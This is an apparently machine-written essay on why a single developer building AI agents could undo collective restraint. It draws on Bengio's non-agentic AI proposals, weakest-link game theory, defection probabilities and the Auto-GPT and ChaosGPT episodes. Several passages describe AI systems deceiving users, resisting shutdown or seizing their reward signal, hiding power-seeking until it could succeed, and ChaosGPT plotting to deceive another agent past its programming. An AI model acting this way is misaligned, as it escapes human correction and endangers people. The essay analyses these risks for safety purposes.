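# Why one developer building AI agents defeats collective restraint

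## Agents, non-agentic AI and what restraint would mean

Many worries about advanced artificial intelligence concern agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. One proposed remedy is to build non-agentic AI instead, meaning systems that predict, explain or answer questions but have no goals of their own and take no actions. Its best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio expects such systems to be both useful and safe, but has warned since 2023 that building them would not stop other people from building agents. If the warning is right, the safety of non-agentic AI depends on collective restraint, in which every actor able to build powerful agents refrains, willingly or under compulsion. An actor that builds them while others abstain is a defector, whether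 it is a criminal gang or a hospital that wants results quickly.

### What makes a system an agent

If asked to cure a disease, a non-agentic AI system would read the literature and trial data and return hypotheses with probabilities attached, such as a 30% chance that blocking a certain enzyme slows the disease. An agent would order the reagents, book time on a laboratory robot, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to order next. Both systems might have the same knowledge of biology. Bengio's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025) proposes using non-agentic AI for tasks such as finding a cure for a chronic disease, and warns of far worse outcomes once autonomous systems have access to the internet, medical laboratories or robotic labour.

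*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from non-agentic AI by breaking agency into three components, each a matter of degree. One is intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Another is affordances, the means a system has to affect the world, such as internet access, code execution or money. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no way to act.

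The remaining component, goal-directedness, is the tendency of a system to select outputs because they bring about some state of the world. A system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has only learned to match the frequencies in its data, and uses them to report the odds that a tissue sample is cancerous, has no preference and therefore no goal. If its designers make it count a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm, it has a very small goal. It is still not dangerous, because it knows only about tissue samples and can only label them.

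The paper's central claim about danger is that a system needs all three components to threaten human control, and that removing any one of them removes most of the risk. The question-answering version of the disease system keeps its intelligence but loses its goals and most of its affordances. It keeps some affordances because people read its answers and act on them. Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system confined to a sealed computer can affect the world through its operators, so their design aims to eliminate goals and also reduces affordances as a backup.

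Language models don't fit neatly into this scheme. A model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed in the paper's sense, although the people who wrote the text were. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters like. But an untuned model can also serve a goal if someone puts it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and stores its outputs. On each call, the scaffold supplies the goal and the results so far, prompts the model to predict what a person with that goal would do next, and carries out that action. Agency in this sense belongs to the model and scaffold together, so someone who inspected only the model could not tell which version of the disease system it came from.

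Curing a disease takes experiments, which an AI that only answers questions can't run. The 2025 paper proposes splitting the work. The AI holds a probability distribution over competing theories and proposes experiments with high expected information gain, meaning those whose results would most reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. Humans decide whether to run them, and the results go into the data for the next round. This seems workable, but it requires a person in every cycle. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, thought an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. If he is right, the people who most want the cure have a reason to prefer an agent despite the danger.

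### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an earlier distinction between tools and agents. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit trying to work out how to build an AI with benevolent goals, for neglecting this difference. The passage, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then reports the calculation to the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well, while the agent carries out A.

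Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In the disease case, P, the quantity to be maximized, might be the number of patients alive after five years. A tool would print a treatment plan, while an agent would begin carrying it out. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" anything, since neither of its steps is an instruction to make P large in the real world, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

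This is close to Bengio's distinction, but a Karnofsky tool still searches for the best action by someone's criterion, whereas Bengio's system only has to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The difference matters because the early objections to tools were mostly about the search. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) pointed out that a plan for curing cancer may be far too complicated for anyone to check, so the program must also choose an explanation, and it needs some criterion for choosing. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program, scored on whether its predictions come true, reports that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Armstrong similarly concluded that writing a trustworthy summary is nearly the whole problem,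 and that a superintelligent tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the most recent account of non-agentic AI, partly addresses this. It distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence events, as an agent would. The proposed system learns from a fixed data set, and nothing its answers cause after release feeds back into that training run as reward or penalty, so it would get no reward for a false report that drives a patient to despair. The paper's safety result depends on assumptions about training that someone would still have to check in a real system.

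### Why the absence of goals might mean safety

The usual argument that agents are dangerous is known as instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits chiefly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to this argument, some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. An agent trying to cure a disease will fail if somebody switches it off, and will probably succeed sooner with more money and computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even though nobody asked it to and it has no ill will. The argument depends on the agent having a final goal, because survival and money are useful to it only as means to that goal. If the operator switches off the question-answering system halfway through a query, the operator doesn't get an answer, but the system had no goal that the shutdown could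 thwart. Many researchers therefore think that a system without goals would not seek power or resist shutdown, however intelligent it was.

Both halves of this are open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the step from "agents tend to avoid shutdown" to "agents will cause a catastrophe" needs substantial further assumptions, partly because a catastrophe would wreck many final goals. For example, an agent whose goal is to cure patients needs living patients. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. In their simplified decision problems, the best strategies tend to avoid shutdown because a system that is off has no further options. Turner and colleagues then conjecture, without much argument, that such strategies accumulate resources at other agents' expense.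 Yudkowsky and Armstrong, as noted above, doubt that a very intelligent question-answerer is safe.

We can still assume, for the sake of argument, that non-agentic AI is safe in its own conduct and that sufficiently powerful agents are not. The case about collective restraint needs both assumptions. If agents were harmless, a developer who built them would pose no problem, and if non-agentic AI were also dangerous, there would be no safety to lose. The remaining question is whether that safety survives if some developers build agents.

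People asked this as soon as Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One commenter imagined that in 2080 any student could build an agent in a week with $200 of computing power, and objected to relying on a "mere gentleman's agreement" that nobody would. Karnofsky had already considered that a programmer might launch an agent to gain power over rivals, and he proposed "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". This was a sensible answer, but in giving it he conceded that the tool's own design does not stop the programmer. The 2026 paper concedes the same about its predictor, whose guarantees cover misalignment arising inside the system but do not prevent anyone from using it as part of an agent.

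### Three things restraint could mean

"Restraint" is a loose word, and whether one defector can defeat it depends on what everyone was supposed to refrain from.

On the strictest reading, restraint means building no AI agents at all, which hardly anyone asks for. Even *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), whose title comes closest, opposes only full autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Taken literally, a rule against all agents would also forbid self-driving cars, and people have already broken it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and its examples include ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. If the safety of non-agentic AI required a world without any agents, that condition would already have failed.

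A more plausible reading is a capability ceiling, under which nobody builds agents above some level of power. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that people might safely operate narrow agents, such as one that drives a car or runs a drug-discovery robot, if limits on what the agent knows and can do keep the risk of losing control small enough. The disease agent would be allowed if it could only operate one laboratory instrument, but presumably not if it could also write software, hire contractors and move money.

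It is hard to decide where to set the ceiling. The same paper expects risk to rise steadily as skills such as hacking and persuasion improve, with no single moment at which AI becomes dangerous. There is also no single scale on which to set the limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so the same model can suggest an experiment and wait for approval or run it without asking. A limit on intelligence alone would ban highly intelligent systems that only answer questions, as well as agents. The rule therefore has to forbid the combination of intelligence, goals and affordances. A law-abiding laboratory could still build the intelligence, which is probably the hardest part, and anyone who got hold of it would only have to add a goal and some affordances.

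Restraint can also mean requiring proof of safety first. In *AI Scientists* (2023), Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe", and the 2025 paper offers a similar choice between not building superintelligent agents and finding a way to make them safe before building them. This is better for patients waiting for a cure than a permanent limit, but it also lets a developer defect in good faith, which a fixed limit would not. Nobody has settled what would count as proof. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, and whether the assurance could ever be more than probabilistic. A company that trusts its own test results will think it has met the condition and may go ahead while everyone else is still waiting.

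A ceiling can be combined with a demand for proof, so that it holds until somebody shows that raising it is safe. This is the most reasonable version of collective restraint, and under it not every company that sells an agent today would be a defector. It is harder to say which companies would be, because no treaty sets the ceiling.

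## Bengio's 2023 argument that one builder is enough

Bengio warned about other people's agents in two blog posts in May 2023. The first, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, appeared on 7 May and proposed a ban on powerful autonomous systems. Near the end, Bengio conceded that people might still build unsafe AI, on purpose or unwittingly, especially if it gave them a military or commercial advantage. He thought preventing that would probably take more coordination than countries are used to, and he wondered whether the current world order was suited to it.

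On 22 May, Bengio (2023) developed this concession into an argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could act in ways catastrophic for a large part of humanity. In his simplest scenario, somebody discovers a recipe for building one, the recipe becomes generally accessible, and "one or a few genocidal humans" follow it.

### The argument in six premises

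The second post contains two hypotheses and three claims, followed by a discussion of who might build a rogue AI and why. With the steps that Bengio leaves implicit, the argument has six premises:

1. Machines can reach human-level intelligence, and a machine that did so would go on to surpass it.
2. Anyone who knows how to build such a machine can make it an agent.
3. A superintelligent agent, meaning one smarter than humans across the board, is potentially rogue unless its goals include human wellbeing, and nobody knows how to guarantee that they do.
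4. The knowledge and hardware needed to build one will become available to many actors.
5. Without very strong controls, at least one of those actors will build one, on purpose or by mistake.
6. One such agent is enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all six are true, we should expect a catastrophe unless every capable actor refrains from building agents. It would not be enough for the best laboratories to build only non-agentic AI.

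Bengio supports the first premise by observing that brains are biological machines, so the principles that make them intelligent should also work in other hardware. A computer would also have advantages over a brain. It could copy itself to other computers and pool what the copies learn, and a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips could use about a million watts of power, compared with 12 watts for a brain.

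On the second premise, a scaffold can already turn a language model into an agent, and Bengio's example was the program Auto-GPT. It would also take little to turn the system he himself proposes into an agent. In the current version of the 7 May post, Bengio describes one neural network that generates theories and another that learns from it to answer questions. If a user asks the second network how to achieve some goal and keeps giving it readings from cameras or instruments, its answers can direct actions in the world.

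Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition, because a system counts as potentially rogue if it *could* cause a catastrophe. Bengio admits that harm might not follow, and that researchers might learn to align such systems with human values. He replies that they haven't yet, and that even a slight misalignment could do great damage if the system were much more powerful than the people around it.

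Premise 6 gets much less support. Bengio says that one or a few people are enough to build a rogue AI and that a rogue AI could be catastrophic, but this doesn't show that it would be. Someone could accept the first five premises and still expect people to catch the agent in time.

### Malice, accidents and competition

Bengio thinks malice is the fastest way to get from premise 4 to premise 5. Some people already want to kill a great many others, out of hatred, religious conviction or psychosis. They are rare and generally lack the means to harm humanity as a whole, but an accessible recipe would give them those means. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge capital and expertise and destroy one city at a time. He also has little faith in built-in safeguards, since users needed only a few months to get around ChatGPT's.

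The user supplies the dangerous goal in this scenario, so it doesn't require AI systems to develop one of their own. But Bengio makes the scenario conditional on code and hardware becoming accessible to many people. As long as building a superintelligent agent takes a large data centre and a team of engineers, a lone attacker probably can't do it.

Many more people might build a rogue AI by accident. An army might want an agent for cyberwar, or a company might find that its product works better with more autonomy. In one of Bengio's examples, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions did not define harm clearly enough. In another, a system learns to seize control of its own reward signal and then does whatever keeps the reward coming, including stopping people from correcting it.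 Bengio compares this with a company that lobbies to change the laws meant to restrain it. These examples rely on the disputed argument about instrumental goals, so they are less certain than the malicious case. But they suggest that well-meaning builders could also create a rogue AI, such as a hospital that wants a cure and trusts its own tests.

Competition could produce a rogue AI without any single reckless decision. Thousands of engineers and hackers make small changes to code and prompts, keep the versions that perform best and share them. If more autonomous systems perform better, autonomy will increase with each round, even if nobody intends this.

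This selection argument is incomplete, because buyers also reject dangerous products. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that a robot cleaner that killed people's cats would not sell, and that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. He is more worried about agents that behave well in every test and seek power later. Buyers would have no reason to reject those, so competition would favour them as much as it favoured safe ones.

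### Why the least careful actor matters most

If premise 6 is true, collective restraint is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines the outcome for everyone. The term comes from economics, where *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared ways that individual contributions can combine into a public good. Economists had usually assumed that the sum of the contributions matters, as it does with cuts to carbon emissions. In a best-shot problem, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if one laboratory finds a vaccine, everyone can have it. In a weakest-link problem, only the smallest contribution counts. If ten families each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the village floods.

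If xᵢ is the amount of care that actor i takes, total safety is x₁ + … + xₙ in a summation problem, the maximum of the xᵢ in a best-shot problem, and the minimum in a weakest-link problem. Extra care by the most careful AI laboratory does not raise the minimum.

Hirshleifer showed that people should underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and that they should underprovide it most under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a family that neglects its stretch of wall floods its own house, and its neighbours can't prevent this by building their stretches higher. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory on volunteers and found strong support for it in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Hirshleifer thought it also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's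 survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Bengio hopes for something similar from governments, and suggests that the United States, China and Russia might agree to a treaty because a rogue AI would threaten all of them.

But people also have to trust each other, and this becomes harder as the group grows. Economists study the problem with the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will choose. In the version that Roberto Weber used in 2006, each player's payoff in dollars works out as

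0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (player's own choice).

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets $0.90. A player who drops to 6 gets $0.80, so nobody gains by deviating from full effort. But choosing 7 is risky, because if one player chooses 1, everyone who chose 7 loses $0.30. A player who chooses 1 is sure of getting $0.30.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from earlier experiments with this game. In 86% of pairs, both players were choosing 7 by the fifth round. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one player was choosing 1 by then, although everyone would have been better off if all had chosen 7. Weber partly remedied this by starting with two players and gradually adding others until there were 12. Several of these groups kept the minimum above 1, provided that newcomers could see the results of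 earlier rounds. None of the groups that began with 12 players did. An agreement on AI might likewise do better if it began with the few most capable developers and admitted others as they caught up, though developers might catch up faster than the agreement could absorb them.

AI developers also have a reason to defect that these players lacked. A developer that builds an agent while others abstain might gain profit or military power. Suppose we offered a bonus to a player who chose 1 while everyone else chose 7. Without the bonus, that player would get $0.30 instead of $0.90, so any bonus above $0.60 would make defecting worthwhile, even though each of the others would lose $0.30.

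With a large enough prize, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the version that supporters of an AI race have in mind. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation, in which countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages.

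Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing also endangers the country that races. It increases the risk that the country wins but loses control of its AI, or that a rival starts a war to stop it from winning. They accept that racing might make sense for a country that was certain its rival would race, but they find such certainty implausible and think each country can influence what the other does.

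Whether fear of catastrophe deters a developer depends on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Suppose a developer would gain G if its agent worked and lose L if the agent caused a catastrophe. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, it would expect to benefit from building if 0.9G were greater than 0.1L, meaning that L was less than nine times G. Most people would consider their own death and everyone else's far more than nine times as bad as losing a business opportunity, so they would hold back. But if the developer put the chance at 0.1%, it would go ahead unless the loss were more than 999 times the gain. Fear therefore deters overconfident developers least. It doesn't deter someone who wants the catastrophe at all, and Carlsmith notes that many people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory or even scientific discovery.

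*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers from AI safety and AI ethics, found that researchers in the two fields, who disagree about much else, broadly agree that competition undermines safety. On this issue, they differ mainly over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

### How the number of actors changes the risk

A small chance of defection by each actor can add up to a large chance that somebody defects. If n actors decide independently, and each builds a dangerous agent with probability p, the chance that at least one builds is

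1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p. If p is 2%, the chance that somebody builds is about 10% with 5 actors and 64% with 50. The chance also grows over time, so if p is 2% per year, five actors reach the same 64% after ten years.

A defector need not be selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) derive the same formula for actors who all want what is best for the world. Each actor estimates the value of an action, with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Even if the errors are unbiased, the most optimistic actor decides what happens. In their example, the action's true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, so each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With only four actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead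 is about 50%. One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it but had not when Thomas Austin released a dozen or two in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about AI without using a formula. He expects that once some actors can build powerful agents, more and more will be able to, unless people work to prevent it. Even if most are careful, some will probably be overconfident, care more about profit than about harm to others, or operate where no regulator can reach them. The careless may also advance faster because they spend less on safety, so the least responsible developers could end up with the most powerful systems. But responsible developers may tend to have more money and talent. Carlsmith adds that many industries have similar dynamics without a race to the bottom on safety, so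 the size of the problem is an empirical question.

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on q, the chance that any given agent causes one. If q is 10%, each actor has a 0.2% chance of building an agent that causes a catastrophe, and the total risk is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 50 actors. The table compares this with the risk under other assumptions, keeping q at 10% except where stated.

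| Assumptions | Chance that somebody builds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actors, p = 2% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 50 actors, p = 2% | 64% | 9.5% |
| 50 actors, p = 1% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 50 actors, p = 2%, q = 5% | 64% | 4.9% |
| 45 actors never build, 5 have p = 20% | 67% | 9.6% |
| 50 actors all make the same choice, p = 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

Real actors don't decide independently. They read the same research, and as Carlsmith points out, if safe agents turn out to be easy to build, they will be easy for everyone. In the extreme case in the last row, all 50 actors make the same choice, so the chance that anybody builds is only 2%. But if they do build, at least one of the 50 agents is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A more realistic case might be a 90% chance of calm, in which p is 0.5%, and a 10% chance of an arms race, in which p is 15.5%. The average is still 2%, but the chance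 that somebody builds falls from 64% to about 30%, and the risk of catastrophe from 9.5% to about 7.6%. The formula for independent actors therefore overstates the danger if their decisions are positively correlated.

It understates the danger if one defection provokes others. Suppose that once one of the 50 has built an agent, each of the remaining 49 has a 20% chance of following. On average, about ten more would do so. Eleven agents, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give a 69% chance of at least one.

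Norms, laws and inspections reduce the risk by lowering p. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm that would help with well-meaning defectors, which is that an actor should ask why nobody else has gone ahead before doing so itself. If ten other laboratories know roughly as much and have all held back, the actor's confidence in its own safety tests is probably mistaken. In a simple version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate of the benefit. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1.

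A safe alternative might also reduce the temptation to defect. In a recent interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he now hopes to build an agent on top of his non-agentic predictor, with similar guarantees of honesty. A hospital that could use such an agent would have less reason to build a dangerous one, but someone who wanted to kill people would have as much reason as before. Bengio had already said in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, that solving alignment would still leave the problem of coordination.

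Bengio recommends better education, mental health care and less inequality, which might reduce the number of people who want to do harm but would take decades. He mentions that some people see the risk as a reason to consider a world government that watches every citizen every second. He rejects this, partly because he expects such a government to focus on keeping power instead of preventing catastrophes.

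Defenders lower q by detecting agents early or by making computers and cities harder to attack. In the simple model, halving q reduces the risk by as much as halving p, as the table shows. In practice, though, a norm works only if the people most likely to break it accept it. If 45 of the 50 actors become perfectly trustworthy and the other five each have a 20% chance of building, the risk is no lower than when all 50 had a 2% chance. A defence could work against those five whether or not they accepted the norm.

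### Whether one agent is enough

The value of q is the weakest part of the argument, since Bengio offers no estimate of it. Carlsmith, whose argument also has six premises, makes the corresponding step a premise of its own. He gave each premise a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to afford to build agents that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion (65%).
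2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive (40%).
4. Some of those in use will seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

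Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, but in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. The 65% for the first premise looks low now that companies sell capable agents.

In assessing premise 5, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that humans would keep control even if power-seeking agents had already done $1 trillion of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below the $16 trillion that economists estimated Covid-19 cost the United States. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the claim that AI systems will seek power from the claim that they will disempower humanity.

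The 40% can't simply replace the 10% used for q. Carlsmith was estimating the combined effect of all the power-seeking agents in the world, so the figure for a single agent should be lower. But he was asking about the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, whereas Bengio's definition requires only a catastrophe for a large part of humanity, which an agent could cause more easily, so this difference should raise the figure. It's hard to say which difference has the larger effect.

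Carlsmith gives several reasons why an agent might seek power and fail to get it. Its success depends on the opposition as well as its own abilities, and an agent smarter than any individual human is not necessarily smarter than a large organisation with good technology. It would need computers, money and somewhere to hide. Making its own advanced chips would require a factory that costs billions of dollars, which people would notice. A laboratory that caught its agent trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut the agent down. Defenders will probably have their own AI too, including non-agentic systems. After a serious incident, governments might ban certain systems or agree on new rules, as countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

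Bengio's main reason for thinking that one agent could be enough is that software, unlike a bomb, can copy itself. He adds that an agent without a body could still exploit security holes and manipulate people. Carlsmith agrees that an agent would be difficult to eradicate once it had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A capable agent might also behave well for years and seek power only once it expected to succeed, so its developer would get no warning from the early failures that usually make technology safer. If AI abilities grew very quickly, people would also have little time to learn from the failures they did see. These arguments don't establish that a single agent would succeed, but they make it hard to defend setting q to zero.

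Collective restraint is a weakest-link problem if one agent can cause a catastrophe by itself, because one defector can then undo everyone else's restraint. But Carlsmith also describes a catastrophe caused by many agents, none of which could have caused it alone. In that case the total matters, as with carbon emissions, so an agreement that covered most developers would still reduce the risk. If one good defence could stop every rogue agent, the problem would be best-shot, and Hirshleifer's result implies that many of those who could build the defence would leave it to somebody else.

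## Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT: turning a language model into an agent

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, on 14 March 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded a program called Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub. It was a scaffold for OpenAI's models that only required the user to type in a goal. Six days later an anonymous user was running a modified copy with instructions to destroy humanity. Bengio used Auto-GPT as his example of how a language model can become an agent. The events of that spring support his view that people can easily try this, but they are much weaker evidence that it works well.

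Trying to turn a language model into an agent didn't take much skill. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, describes BabyAGI, a simpler program by Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who said he was primarily an investor and not a software developer. His first version did not carry out the steps it proposed, but this made little difference. The code was public and adding actions was easy, so within weeks other developers had published versions that acted on the internet.

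According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT's user told it to destroy humanity and to seek global dominance and immortality. It ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, through OpenAI's official interface. The user chose a "continuous" mode, in which the program would keep going until it had finished. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then started a second AI agent to do more research. When that agent answered that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

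When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video of the attempt got over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

ChaosGPT suggests that p, the chance that an actor builds a dangerous agent, can't be tiny for every member of the public. Somebody gave an agent the worst available goal within a week, though probably as a stunt. But q, the chance that the agent causes a catastrophe, was practically zero. Whether the case should worry anyone depends on why the program failed and whether that reason still holds.

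### How the loop works

A harmless task makes the mechanism easier to see. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions for testing AI assistants, most of which take several steps to answer. One of the easier ones asks how many people enrolled in a certain 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. A scaffold might handle it like this:

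1. The user states the goal. The scaffold puts it at the top of a text, followed by a list of available actions, such as searching the web, opening a page or giving a final answer.
2. The scaffold sends the whole text to the model and requests the next action. The model returns a line of text, such as a search for the trial's name.
3. The scaffold runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the results to the text, which serves as the agent's memory.
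5. The scaffold goes back to step 2 with the longer text. This time the model might choose to open the trial's page, and on the next round to answer "90", which is correct. The loop then stops.

The model only produces text in this process. To turn this research assistant into ChaosGPT, a user just has to change the goal in step 1 and find a model that doesn't refuse.

Today's commercial agents use the same loop. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. GitHub's *Agent loop*, a guide to its own coding agent, calls the scaffold "purely mechanical" because it runs whatever tool the model requests and calls the model again. The model also determines when to stop. If the scaffold is this simple, a law against writing one would be nearly impossible to enforce.

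### Getting actions out of a predictor

In the loop above, the model proposes a plausible next step. A system that estimates probabilities accurately, like the one Bengio wants to build, could be used more directly. The scaffold lists some possible actions, obtains for each one the probability that it would lead to the goal, and carries out the action with the highest figure. If A is the set of possible actions and h is everything that has happened so far, it chooses

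a* = the action a in A that maximises P(goal achieved | a, h).

For the acne question, the predictor might give an 80% chance of success for searching the official trial registry, 30% for searching news sites and 1% for guessing. It has no preference among the three and would give the same numbers to someone who wanted the search to fail. A line of ordinary code adds the preference by picking the option with the largest number. So a predictor can be honest and have no goals, and still supply nearly everything an agent needs.

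Rob Wiblin told Bengio in the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that critics thought such an oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio did not dispute this. The agent he hopes to build relies on the same conversion, except that the question put to the oracle is whether an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Somebody who copied the method could leave out the safety goal. Bengio acknowledged that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, the check that blocks harmful actions, or tell the AI to fend for itself.

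The conversion is harder in practice than the formula suggests. A person or program has to list the possible actions, and the list may omit the first step of a good plan. A scaffold that considers 20 actions at each of 50 steps needs 1,000 predictions for one task. The value of an early step also depends on what the agent will do later, so the predictor has to forecast the behaviour of an agent that its own predictions guide.

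Choosing the action with the highest estimate also tends to select actions that the predictor has overrated. Suppose 20 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will then average about 69%. An agent built this way would be overconfident and would often make mistakes. But these errors shrink as the predictor improves, so progress on the non-agentic system would also improve any agent made from it.

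### Why the 2023 programs failed

In 2023, wrapping a model in a loop was not enough to make it a capable agent. Mialon and colleagues tested Auto-GPT with GPT-4 on their questions and called the results disappointing, although one of the researchers worked for the AutoGPT project. A table in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists Auto-GPT's average score as 5%, compared with 4% for GPT-4 alone and 91% for humans. The loop raised the score on the easiest questions from about 10% to 15% but lowered it on the middle level, and neither version answered any of the hardest questions correctly.

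GPT-4 did better, at about 15%, when a person selected its tools for each question. This suggests that the tools were useful but Auto-GPT was bad at using them by itself. Mialon and colleagues thought its prompts and settings might be part of the cause, so better scaffolds might have fixed some of the problem.

By 2025 agents were far better at the same kind of question. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested several models in two scaffolds on 165 GAIA questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% in the first scaffold and 50.3% in the second, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% and 57.6%. The scaffold made little difference for GPT-4.1 and a difference of about seven points for Opus 4, but the choice of model mattered more.

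These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training models to act, since the newer models also knew more. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by further training one model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3-32B, on examples of an agent at work. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that the model must fix without breaking anything else, rose from 24.4% to 49.5%. Qwen could already call tools fairly well, so it wasn't a pure predictor at the start, but the result shows how much a model can gain from practice at acting while its size and original training stay the same.

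So the reply to the conversion argument has some force. A defector with only a predictor and a scaffold may get something like Auto-GPT, and building a competent agent requires further training. How much protection this offers depends on how hard that training is.

### What it costs to train an agent

The training data are trajectories, records of everything an agent read, reasoned and did during a task. The cheaper method is to collect trajectories from a strong agent, the teacher, and train a weaker model to imitate them. Shen and colleagues gave their teacher a randomly chosen function in a code library, told it vaguely that there was a bug nearby, and recorded the change it made. The teacher then wrote a description of that change and tried to reproduce it from the description alone. Both attempts could serve as training data.

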